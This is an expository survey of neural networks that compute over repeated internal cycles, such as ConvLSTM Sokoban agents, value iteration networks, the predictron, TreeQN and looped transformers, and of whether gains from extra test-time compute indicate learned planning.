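# Algorithmic function approximation: neural networks that compute in internal cycles, and whether gains from more compute show planning

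## Background: neural networks, planning and the puzzle game Sokoban

In algorithmic function approximation, a neural network learns a function as a procedure, which it runs over several internal cycles before giving an answer. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used the term in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), a study of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The networks solved more puzzles when they had extra time before the first move, and the researchers took this as one sign that the networks had learned to plan without a built-in planner. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the extra computation does inside the network. In a conventional planning program, by contrast, the purpose of each extra step is clear from the code.

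### Networks with and without memory

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input, such as the pixels of a game screen, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces the output. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

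A table with one entry for every possible input could do the same job in a tiny problem. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), explains that a table fails in a large problem because its size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. They use "function approximation" for all methods that do without a table and can therefore apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones.

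In a feedforward network, the simplest design, the numbers pass through each layer once, from first to last. The engineer chooses the number of layers in advance, so the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, whether a puzzle takes three moves to solve or a hundred.

A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it uses the same parameters to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the current input. Recurrent networks are usually applied to sequences, such as sentences or videos, where the hidden state carries forward relevant information from earlier in the sequence.

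Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal fades on its way back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a memory cell and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. The cell changes by the rule

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ

where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content c survives, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content g enters. A further gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

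An ordinary LSTM stores its state as a flat list, which discards the layout of an image or a board. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ConvLSTM, which keeps that layout, to forecast rainfall from radar maps. Its state is a grid with a small vector on every square. Each vector's next value depends on the inputs and past states of the squares around it, so one update moves information only a short distance. Shi and colleagues note that the area of the input that can influence a square widens with each update, provided the update uses information from beyond that square. On a game board, a wall at one end affects the computation at the other end only after several updates, unless the designer adds a shortcut. Extra updates can therefore help simply by letting information travel further across the board.

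### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It isn't told which action is correct, so it has to find behaviour that brings a high return. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on.

The policy assigns a probability to each available action. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. One network can output both, as the networks of Guez and colleagues do. Training compares the return after a move with the value the network had predicted. It then adjusts the parameters to make the move more probable in that situation if the return was higher than predicted, or less probable if it was lower.

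In this field, a model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Moerland and colleagues define it as something that lets an agent return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time, much as people do in their heads. An agent without a model must continue from the state its last action led to. In their classification, a planning algorithm uses a model to work out a solution around the current state, which it may then discard, while a reinforcement learning algorithm stores a policy or value function for the whole range of states. Model-based agents do both, and model-free agents learn a policy or value function from reward without a separate, explicit model.

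"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, not what its parameters encode after training. A network with enough capacity might in principle learn to predict the effects of its own actions because doing so earned reward.

### Planning by tree search

Researchers disagree about how to define planning, but tree search counts as planning under all their definitions. A chess program that uses tree search starts from the current position, the root of the tree, and applies the rules to generate the position after every legal move, then the positions after every reply, and so on. It cannot follow the game to its end, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a value function. It then passes the scores back towards the root, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best resulting score. A puzzle has no opponent, so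 the program looks for the best sequence of moves.

The computation a search needs rises steeply with depth. With thirty legal moves in each position, a search six moves deep ends in 729 million positions. Practical programs therefore search some lines more deeply than others. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known method of this kind, follows promising lines deep into the tree before it has tried everything near the root. According to Moerland and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, simulated 1,600 lines of roughly 200 moves each for every move it played.

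More search usually gives better moves because the value function is only an estimate. A deeper search replaces part of the estimate with the actual consequences of a move, and a wider search can find good moves that looked poor at first. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in Sokoban. Their Monte Carlo tree search, which had a perfect model of the game, solved 87% of levels with an average of 25,000 simulated steps per level and 95% with 100,000, which reduced failures by more than half.

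The benefit depends on the quality of the model. The same study also tested a simpler search that estimated each move's value from a short simulated line of play. Its performance collapsed when it used a learned model that made visible errors, such as missing or duplicated boxes.

### Sokoban

Sokoban appeared in Japan around 1980. The player walks through a walled grid in four directions and pushes a box by walking into it, as long as the square beyond the box has no wall or other box. The player can never pull a box. A level is complete when every box stands on a target square.

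Sokoban is hard because the player can push boxes but not pull them. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when an agent should commit to a sequence of moves, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can always undo a mistake. In Sokoban, the player can never move a box out of a corner. If the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the player can keep moving. Two boxes side by side against a wall are also stuck permanently. Less obviously, pushing a box onto its target too early may block the only corridor another box can use.

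*Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) concludes from this that step-by-step decisions fail and that players must work out a complete plan before they move. This conclusion is stronger than the rules justify, because they guarantee only that some early pushes make a puzzle unsolvable for reasons that show up much later. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network can avoid such pushes by recognising patterns, without forming a plan.

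Culberson proved in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He showed that a level can imitate a computer with limited memory, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer accepts its input. Most researchers believe that no method solves all PSPACE-complete problems quickly.

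*Sokoban* (1999), a talk on search methods, puts the number of possible positions in human-designed levels at about 10⁹⁸, compared with 10¹⁹ for Rubik's Cube. It gives an average solution length of 260 steps for these levels.

Both facts concern large levels, but the networks discussed here play small ones. In a 10 by 10 grid with a solid border and four boxes, the boxes and the player can stand in at most 38 million arrangements, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all. The difficulty for a network is the number of different levels. Weber and colleagues generated 40 million levels and found that fewer than 0.7% were repeats, so an agent that had only memorised solutions would not know how to solve a new level. There is also no general recipe to learn. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) contrast Sokoban with the Tower of Hanoi, where one simple pattern solves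 the puzzle at any size. In Sokoban, moving a single box can open or block paths, and each map needs its own solution.

### The Boxoban levels

Most experiments on Sokoban networks use Boxoban, a public collection of levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released in *boxoban levels*. Every level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets.

The generator, from Weber and colleagues, works backwards from a solved position. It first uses a random walk to carve corridors out of solid wall. It then places the targets and the player at random, puts a box on each target, and plays the game in reverse, pulling boxes away from their targets in a search of up to 300 actions. Every position it reaches is solvable, because the player can retrace the pulls as pushes. The generator scores each position by multiplying the total distance the boxes have moved by the number of times the player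 switched boxes, and keeps the position with the highest score. The second factor favours levels in which the player has to alternate between boxes.

The collection has three grades of difficulty:

| Set | Number of levels | Condition for including a level |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | None beyond the generator's own score |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | A small network failed it in ten attempts |
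| Hard | 3,332 | A larger network failed it in ten attempts |

The small network was a single-layer ConvLSTM that solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. Guez and colleagues reset its hidden state at every move, so it carried nothing over between moves. For the hard set they used a three-layer ConvLSTM that kept its memory between moves, trained on unfiltered and medium levels together until it solved about 85%.

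A "medium" level is therefore one that defeated a network with no memory and a single pass through its recurrent layer per move. Such a level doesn't necessarily have a long solution or seem difficult to people. A network that can accumulate computation over several moves has an obvious opportunity to do better on these levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the easier sets contain occasional difficult levels, so the grades overlap a little.

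Random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only at the end would have almost no reward to learn from. Weber and colleagues therefore gave +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step and a limit of 120 steps. Later studies keep this scheme, though Guez and colleagues list the step penalty as 0.01. The −1 stops an agent from collecting reward by pushing the same box on and off a target. The +1 rewards placing a box early even when that makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to learn to forgo the reward in those cases.

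### Compute in training and compute at test

Training a Sokoban network commonly takes a billion moves, and training compute is all the arithmetic used to adjust the network's parameters. Test-time compute is the arithmetic the trained network does on one input, with its parameters fixed.

Training compute and test-time compute can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a two-player game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a learned policy and value function with tree search. Each search covered 64 positions during training. Jones then had the trained networks play with searches of 1 to 512 positions, and found that larger searches made the same network substantially stronger, up to a plateau. On the 9 by 9 board,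 a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well, down to the minimum search of a single position.

Jones had expected improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. On reflection, he thought the two kinds of compute were easy to exchange because computation at test time has to improve the answer to only one position, while training has to improve the answers to all positions at once.

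We know why more test-time compute helps AlphaZero, because programmers wrote its search, which visits more positions when given more compute. A recurrent network that runs for longer also uses more test-time compute with fixed parameters, but its code specifies only that the same layers run again.

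## What algorithmic function approximation is, and how it differs from reading a sequence

Guez and colleagues used the term "algorithmic function approximation" without defining it, but both times they applied it to networks that learn a procedure for planning. In their introduction, they use it for earlier networks whose wiring imitates a planning method such as tree search. Training determines what each part of such a network computes, so the network can learn its own planning algorithm, suited to its environment. In their discussion, they apply the term to their own network, although its wiring doesn't imitate a planner. They write that this network appears to compute its plan over many steps, which would explain why extra time helps.

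Moerland and colleagues adopted the term "algorithmic function approximation" for learned approximators that make several internal cycles to improve their predictions. They see this as continuing a trend. In computer vision, learned features gradually replaced hand-designed ones, and the same may happen to whole algorithms. The definition appears in a section on learning to plan, but it doesn't mention actions or plans, so it would also cover a network that sharpens a blurred photograph over several passes.

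The wider definition is better for asking whether a network plans. If "algorithmic function approximation" already meant learned planning, anyone who applied the term to a network would be assuming that it plans. Under the wider definition, researchers can show that a network's answers improve over its cycles, but they still have to find out what the cycles do.

The word "algorithmic" may also suggest more than the definition requires. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2019), in *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture*, set a much higher standard by requiring a learned algorithm to work on unseen and more complex tasks, on data in a different encoding, and in a different domain, just as one sorting procedure can sort numbers or names. They trained a modular network on small Sokoban-like tasks that took at most 15 computation steps, and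 the resulting procedure later solved a task that took 330,631 steps. They trained the modules that handle the raw data separately, until those modules made no errors. A module that is right 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake in only 36.6% of runs. Repeating a step can therefore multiply errors as well as improve an answer, and a network that fits the definition of Moerland and colleagues may work only for a limited number of cycles on one kind of task.

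### The definition in symbols

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form of such a network as output(rᵏ(encode(x))). Here x is the input and rᵏ means that the network applies the block of layers r k times in a row. Written out, with s for the network's state:

s(0) = encode(x)

s(n+1) = r(s(n)), for n = 0, 1, …, k−1

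answer = output(s(k))

The block r has the same parameters in every cycle, so doubling k doubles the arithmetic done in r without adding parameters. If r has three layers, k cycles give an effective depth of 3k layers, plus the layers of the encoder and the output.

Many designs use s(n+1) = r(s(n), x) instead, so that the block reads the input again in every cycle. In each cycle, the network that Ghugare and colleagues built computes a proposed new state from x and the old state, and a gate then mixes the proposal with the old state. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) explain in *Solve the Loop* that designers often start the state at zero or at random noise, which contains no information about the problem. One reason to read the input in every cycle, they add, is that a block that sees only its own state can drift to the same end state whatever the input was.

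With shared weights, a network can use more compute without having more parameters, and Ghugare and colleagues prove that more compute alone can allow a better policy. They represent a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and cap the length of its program. If one time budget exceeds another by more than a logarithmic factor, there is some task on which the best policy within the larger budget does arbitrarily better than every policy within the smaller one. They also prove that on some tasks, a policy with little compute performs perfectly on all the training problems but does arbitrarily worse than the best policy on infinitely many longer ones. The theorems show that such tasks exist, but not whether training would find the better policy or what kind of procedure that policy would follow.

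### Two clocks

Recurrence over a sequence looks almost the same on paper. Pang and Werbos (1998), in *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, separated the two with a pair of indices. A slow index t counts the frames of incoming data, and a fast index n counts the computing cycles within one frame. Their illustration is a camera that delivers about 32 pictures a second to a chip whose cycle takes a microsecond, which leaves time for some 30,000 cycles per picture. In the present notation, t counts environment steps, and the two kinds of recurrence are:

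Reading a sequence: s(t) = r(s(t−1), x(t))

Internal cycles: s(t, n+1) = r(s(t, n), x(t))

When a network reads a sequence, each application of r takes in a new input. In algorithmic function approximation, x is indexed by t but not by n, so the input stays the same through all the cycles.

A network that reads a sentence one word at a time applies its layers once per word, so if it stops after eight words of a ten-word sentence, it misses the last two. A network that computes in internal cycles has the whole input from the start, and the number of cycles can be chosen freely. A network that does better after more sequence steps may therefore have received more information. That can't explain an improvement after more internal cycles, because they add only computation.

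The wiring alone doesn't determine which kind of recurrence is taking place. Suppose a network that normally runs N cycles per environment step receives the same picture for m steps in a row and carries its state over between them. The index t advances m times, but since x(t) never changes, the result is the same as running N × m cycles on one picture. Guez and colleagues gave their networks extra time in this way, using "thinking steps" in which environment time passes but the input stays the same.

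### A worked example: marking a maze

In a maze on a square grid with a solid outer wall, every square inside is either wall or free, and two of the free squares are the start and the goal. At first, only the goal has a mark. In each cycle, every free square directly above, below, left or right of a marked square also gets a mark, and marks are never removed. The maze counts as solved when the start has a mark, because this proves that a route exists.

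The first cycle marks the free squares one step from the goal, and the second marks those two steps away. After k cycles, the marked squares are exactly those whose shortest route to the goal has at most k steps, because each square at distance k has a neighbour at distance k−1 that was marked one cycle earlier. In the notation above, x is the maze, encode marks the goal, r is the marking rule, and output reads the start square.

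Now take a test set with equal numbers of mazes whose shortest routes are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 steps long:

| Cycles k | Route lengths within reach | Share of mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 4, 8 | 40% |
| 12 | 4, 8, 12 | 60% |
| 16 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 80% |
| 20 | all five | 100% |

Every row uses the same rule, and only the number of cycles differs. This is about the simplest procedure that improves with more test-time compute. Whether it counts as planning depends on how we define planning.

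The share of mazes solved rises steadily in the table because the routes differ in length. A single maze with a 12-step route stays unsolved for eleven cycles and is solved on the twelfth. If every route in the test set were 20 steps long, the share solved would stay at 0% through cycle 19 and jump to 100% at cycle 20. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the test set as much as on the procedure. So a cycle can "improve" the prediction in two senses, by raising the average score over many inputs or by bringing the hidden state closer to a solution while the visible answer stays wrong.

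A neural network can carry out this rule with very few parameters. Larsen and Druckmann (2022), in *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*, worked out the weights for a close relative of the maze task, which is to label every bright pixel that a chain of bright pixels connects to the edge of an image. Their network has one unit per pixel, with a value near +1 for "marked" and near −1 for "unmarked". In each cycle a unit adds up its four neighbours' values times a weight w, its own pixel (+1 or −1) times a weight α, and a constant b. It becomes marked if the total is positive. Larsen and Druckmann derive three inequalities that the weights have to satisfy, and the values w = 1, α = 4 and b = −1 satisfy them:

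- A free square with one marked neighbour gets (1 − 3) + 4 − 1 = 1, so it becomes marked.
- A free square with no marked neighbour gets −4 + 4 − 1 = −1, so it stays unmarked.
- A wall with four marked neighbours gets 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so it stays unmarked too.

For the maze, the goal also needs a strong constant input to keep it marked. Apart from that input, every square uses the same three numbers in every cycle.

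Larsen and Druckmann also trained ordinary feedforward networks, with up to thirty layers, on their pixel task. When both methods had only two steps, the feedforward network got 3.54% of pixels wrong and the marking rule got 13.1% wrong. Given enough cycles, the rule makes no errors. A rule that works at every distance can therefore be less accurate than an approximation when there are few steps, so training a network for a small, fixed number of cycles doesn't particularly favor the general rule.

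Pang and Werbos wanted a network to learn a maze procedure from examples. The task was harder than marking squares, because the network had to output the remaining distance to the goal for every free square. A robot can then reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring square with the smallest number. The network ran for 20 cycles and used five distinct neurons, repeated at every square. It learned the task, which conventional feedforward networks had failed to do.

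On the maze task, the network succeeded when training traced the error back through all 20 cycles, and failed with a popular shortcut that adjusts the weights by looking only at the last cycle and treating the state that enters it as given. Pang and Werbos show why the shortcut can go wrong with two cycles of a one-number network, y(1) = A·y(0) + B·X and y(2) = A·y(1) + B·X. For each unit added to B, y(2) changes by X through the last cycle and by A·X through the first, or (1 + A)·X in total. The shortcut counts only the X from the last cycle. If A is −2, the true effect is −X, so the shortcut pushes B in the wrong direction.

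### A network that carries its state from move to move

Pang and Werbos noted that a network can use both kinds of recurrence at once. The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues, does. At each move it reads the board, runs N internal cycles on it, chooses an action, and starts the next move from the state in which it ended this one:

s(t) = f(… f(f(s(t−1), x(t)), x(t)) …, x(t)), with f applied N times

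A standard recurrent network makes one pass through its layers per environment step (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). The DRC(3,3) has three layers and passes through them three times per step, so it applies nine layers in sequence before each move. By the tenth move, information from the first position may have passed through 90 layers.

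In Sokoban the whole board is visible at every move, so the network doesn't have to remember anything it can no longer see. If the carried-over state is useful, it is probably because it saves intermediate results. Guez and colleagues similarly point out that feedforward networks cannot store the steps of an iterative computation from one move to the next, so they have to start again each time.

An experiment on a trained DRC(3,3) supports this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified 59 hidden-state channels that seemed to hold the network's future moves. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. When the researchers set the carried-over values of these channels to zero, the network had to recompute them from the latest observation, and its solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.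 The number of channels explains little of this gap, since zeroing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The DRC therefore fits the definition, although its cycles don't all work on the same input. Successive boards differ by one move, and most of what the network computed for one board remains valid for the next. The parameter N is only the number of cycles since the board last changed, so the computation behind a move can be several times longer than N cycles.

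### Layers that refine an answer without sharing weights

A network can also improve an answer step by step without repeating the same layers. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input: h(i+1) = h(i) + Fᵢ(h(i)), where each block i has its own parameters. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that the blocks within one stage of the network all estimate the same features, and that each block slightly improves the estimate. They tested this on a 50-layer image-recognition network by comparing each block's output with the final output of its stage over 5,000 images. In three of the four stages, the average difference was close to zero and the spread narrowed from block to block, as it should if the blocks are refining one estimate. Earlier experiments by other researchers also supported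 this view, since removing a single layer reduced a conventional 15-layer network's accuracy almost to chance but did little harm to residual networks.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found that the early blocks of a residual network change the representation a great deal, and that removing one can severely damage the network's performance. Later blocks make small corrections that tend to reduce the network's error, and they mostly fix images that were narrowly misclassified.

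When Jastrzębski and colleagues made the later blocks share weights, the activations grew out of control and the network overfitted, even though those blocks do similar work. They could only partly fix these problems. Refining an estimate with different layers is therefore not the same as repeating one layer, even where the intermediate results look alike. A stack of 20 layers could apply the maze rule once per layer and solve the same mazes as the rule repeated 20 times, but a route of 21 steps would need another layer, which would first have to be trained. Such a network falls outside the definition because it can only use more compute by adding parameters.

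The distinction isn't sharp, because designers can share weights to different degrees. *Reshape and Recur* (2026) studies sequence-processing networks with six blocks that repeat after a chosen period. With a period of one, a single block runs six times, and with a period of six, all the blocks differ. These networks also carry a state along the sequence, so they have one recurrence along the input and another through the network's depth.

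A network with shared weights can still do something different in each cycle. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes an image generator that applies one block 20 times. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, the generator scored 21.27 when the block received the number of the current cycle as an extra input and 45.45 when it didn't. The paper concludes that weight sharing works only if the block has information about how far along it is. That may hold for this generator, but the maze rule and the DRC don't need such information. A block that relies on the cycle number follows a schedule of 20 different steps, and it's unclear what a 21st would do.

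### Running until nothing changes

Once every free square reachable from the goal is marked, further cycles of the marking rule change nothing, and the state has reached a fixed point. Pang and Werbos defined their network's output as the limit of its state over infinitely many cycles, though in practice they stopped at 20.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built language models around this idea. A large network proposes an answer as a list of numbers, and a smaller one refines it. A solver then looks for a state that the smaller network would leave unchanged, and stops when the remaining change is small enough or it reaches a maximum number of steps. Nobody has to choose k, which varies with the input. The solver also combines several recent states to finish faster, so the intermediate states can differ from those that plain repetition would produce. The model fits the definition because it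 applies the same weights to the same input until the answer stops improving. But what it has learned is easier to describe by the condition its final state should meet than by the steps that lead there.

As these models trained, their first proposal unexpectedly moved closer and closer to the fixed point. By the end, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss. The models had relied on repeated refinement during training but hardly needed it afterwards. So a trained network that gains nothing from extra cycles may still have used cycles to acquire its ability.

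### Reasoning in writing

Language models pose the hardest case. Most of them are transformers, networks that take in a text and predict its next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that writes out a chain of thought produces intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define this process and its counterpart, a transformer that runs in a loop, in nearly parallel terms. With T for the transformer, they amount to:

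Written chain of thought: text(k+1) = text(k) followed by T(text(k))

Looped transformer: s(k+1) = T(s(k))

By the two-index test, the written chain is a case of reading a sequence, because each pass takes in a new token. But the model produced that token itself, so it adds no new information about the problem. If the text counts as part of the model's state, writing is a kind of cycle. Writing often improves the answer without changing the weights.

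Moerland and colleagues speak of *internal* cycles, which suggests leaving written reasoning out. Separating the two is also practical because looping passes on the entire hidden state, whereas a written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A model that reasons in writing also keeps other intermediate results in memory to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.

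Xu and Sato prove that this affects how many steps a computation takes. They represent a problem as a graph of small operations, some of which have to wait for the results of others. A looped transformer of sufficient size can carry out all operations that are ready at the same time, so it needs about as many cycles as the longest chain of dependent operations. A written chain handles one operation per token and needs about as many tokens as there are operations. For a 10 by 10 maze with 64 inner squares and a route of 20 steps, this means 20 cycles against 1,280 tokens, if the model copies the marking rule literally. (A cleverer written search would visit each square only once.)

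Writing out tokens also has an advantage, because a model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Xu and Sato prove that this randomness lets the model estimate the number of solutions to some problems whose solutions a deterministic loop cannot count exactly. Their theorems concern what a transformer with suitable parameters could compute, but training may not find those parameters.

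Some designs fall between looping and writing out tokens. Xu and Sato analyse one in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in place of a token, so it extends its input without writing anything. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a family of transformers that both loop and write. Within certain limits, looping L times per token reduces both the number of tokens and the length of text that must fit in the model's context by a factor of L. Neither the length of such a model's written reasoning nor its number of cycles fully measures its test-time compute.

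## Networks built in the shape of a planning algorithm

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups built networks whose architecture imitates a planning algorithm. They decided in advance what each internal cycle was for, whereas the DRC's cycles have no assigned purpose.

A conventional planner combines a model with planning operations, which determine which predictions to make and how to combine them. Chess programmers write both by hand. Moerland and colleagues call model-based reinforcement learning "implicit" when training adjusts the model, the planning operations or both so that the final output, such as a value or an action, is correct.

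### A fixed planner with a learned model: value iteration networks

Value iteration is a classic planning method that computes the value of every state at once. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeats two steps:

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′), summed over all next states s′

Vₙ₊₁(s) = the maximum of Qₙ(s, a) over all actions a

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, P is the probability that the action leads to s′, and Q is the value of taking that action first. With enough repetitions, V converges to the values of the best possible policy. But the method needs R and P, which an agent doesn't have if it only sees a picture of a map.

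Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Value Iteration Networks* that, on a grid, both steps are ordinary neural network operations with weights that training can adjust. Their network works as follows:

1. A few layers turn the picture of the map into a reward map R̂, with one number per square.
2. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights around every square, combines R̂ with the current value map V. It produces one action-value map per action:

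   Q⁽ᵏ⁾(a, s) = Σ [ Pᴿ(a, δ) R̂(s+δ) + Pⱽ(a, δ) V⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s+δ) ], summed over the offsets δ

The offsets δ cover a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and the learned weights Pᴿ and Pⱽ replace the transition probabilities.
3. Each square keeps its highest action value: V⁽ᵏ⁾(s) = the maximum of Q⁽ᵏ⁾(a, s) over all actions a.
4. The network runs steps 2 and 3 K times, with the same weights and the same R̂.
5. It reads the action values at the agent's square, and a small final network turns them into probabilities for the next move.

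One internal cycle is therefore one round of value iteration. Suppose R̂ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the weights for "right" add the reward of the square to the right and 0.9 times that square's value. After one cycle, the square to the left of the goal has a value of 1. The next square to the left gets its first value, 0.9, in the second cycle, and the one after that gets 0.81 in the third. The goal's influence spreads one square per cycle, like the marks in the maze example. Tamar and colleagues therefore chose K in proportion to the size of the grid.

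Tamar and colleagues trained the value iteration network mainly on examples of shortest routes, without specifying the rewards. It learned a reward map that was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. On new 28 by 28 maps, it reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a conventional convolutional network and 76.6% for one whose first layer spanned the whole map. The network with the map-wide first layer chose the wrong move slightly less often than the value iteration network, in 9% of cases against 11%. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the value iteration network makes its errors at less important points of the route.

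To test whether depth alone explained the result, they also gave each of the K cycles its own weights. On 16 by 16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. The network with separate weights could represent everything the original could, but had many more parameters to learn.

The planning module helped less where the agent could recognise the right move directly. In one task, the agent had to follow links through a children's edition of Wikipedia to a page that matched a short query. Starting from the root page, a network with the planning module succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and one without it succeeded on 1,025. Starting from random pages, where the agent may first have to go back up and change branches, the network with the module succeeded 346 times out of 4,000, and the one without it 304 times.

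A weakness of the design is its use of the same weights at every square. As *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out, the transition probabilities then cannot depend on position, so the module treats a step into a wall like any other step. It can discourage the step only through the learned reward map, which therefore has to carry information about walls that would otherwise belong in the transition model. If a wall square next to the goal has a value of 5 and the open detour is worth 2, stepping into the wall is worth R̂ + 0.9 × 5, where R̂ is the wall's reward. The module prefers the detour only if R̂ is below −2.5. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found in experiments that allowing every action everywhere was harmful, and that the trained agent often got trapped in a local minimum of its value function and stopped moving.

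### Planning without a map: the predictron and TreeQN

A value iteration network needs a grid or a graph on which to place its values. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) removed that requirement in *The Predictron*. An encoder turns the input into an abstract state, and each internal cycle computes the next abstract state, a reward r and a discount γ. A separate small network estimates the value v that remains from each state onwards. After k cycles, the estimated return is:

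gᵏ = r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²(… + γᵏ⁻¹(rᵏ + γᵏvᵏ)…))

With k = 0, the estimate is a direct guess, v⁰. Each further cycle replaces part of the guess with one more imagined reward, much as a deeper search replaces part of a chess program's estimate. The output is a weighted average of the estimates for all k. The network computes the weights for each input, so it can rely on fewer cycles when the prediction is easy.

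Training only pushes these estimates towards the return that followed, so an abstract step need not correspond to a step in the environment. In one experiment, the predictron had to mark every square of a maze that a fixed policy would visit from a given start. It was trained only on completed paths, yet its cycles filled in the path stretch by stretch, often several moves at a time. Silver and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of sequential plans, but because the policy was fixed, the network was predicting a route rather than choosing one. In a simulated game of pool, a program outside the network listed 256 possible shots and picked the one with the best prediction from the predictron. This pocketed 27 balls in 50 episodes, against 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

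Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) brought the choice between actions inside the network in *TreeQN and ATreeC*. From the abstract state z, TreeQN predicts a next state for every action a:

z′ = z + tanh(Wz + b)

zₐ = z′ + tanh(Wₐz′)

The first line covers changes that happen regardless of the agent's action, and the second adds the effect of the action. One internal cycle applies both lines to every state on the current level of the tree, so with four actions, successive levels contain 4, 16 and 64 predicted states. The network also predicts a reward for each action and a value for each state, and passes these back to the root.

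The back-up rule is fixed. It averages the values of the actions, giving more weight to higher values, so two branches worth 1 and 2 are combined into 1.73. With a strict maximum, training could adjust only the best branch. TreeQN outputs the resulting action values, while ATreeC converts them into probabilities and trains them as a policy.

In a box-pushing game modelled on Sokoban, TreeQN learned faster and scored higher with two or three levels than with one, but extra levels made no clear difference to ATreeC. On the Atari game Seaquest, TreeQN scored 9,302 with one level and 8,241 with two. The same kind of agent scored 3,465 without a tree and 3,575 with extra repeated layers that didn't branch. Looking further ahead therefore added nothing on Seaquest, and most of the gain came with the first level, which splits a value into an immediate reward and the value of the next state.

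### A given model with learned planning: imagination-augmented agents

To build their imagination-augmented agent, Weber and colleagues first trained a model to predict the next frame and reward. They then froze the model and trained the rest of the agent to use its predictions. In each internal cycle, a small policy network picks an action and the model predicts the result. The agent runs one simulation for each possible first action, and each simulation is usually five steps long. An LSTM reads each simulation from the last frame to the first and summarises it. The final layers combine these summaries with the output of an ordinary network that receives only the real board. The agent has no built-in rule for preferring the simulation with the highest predicted reward.

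The agent solved 85% of Sokoban levels, while a standard network solved under 60% and a larger one solved 70%. An agent that simulated 15 steps solved over 90%, though Weber and colleagues trained a separate agent for each simulation length.

The most informative control was a "copy model", which returns the current frame unchanged whatever the action. An agent with this model has as many trainable parameters and does as much computation as the full agent, but it gets no predictions. In Sokoban it did far worse than the full agent. In a simplified Pac-Man, the result depended on the task. When the agent had to hunt ghosts, it scored 33 with the copy model and 334 with the real model. On the regular version of the game, it scored 919 with the copy model and 859 with the real model, while the standard network scored 192, so the agent could get the whole improvement over the standard network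 without simulating the future.

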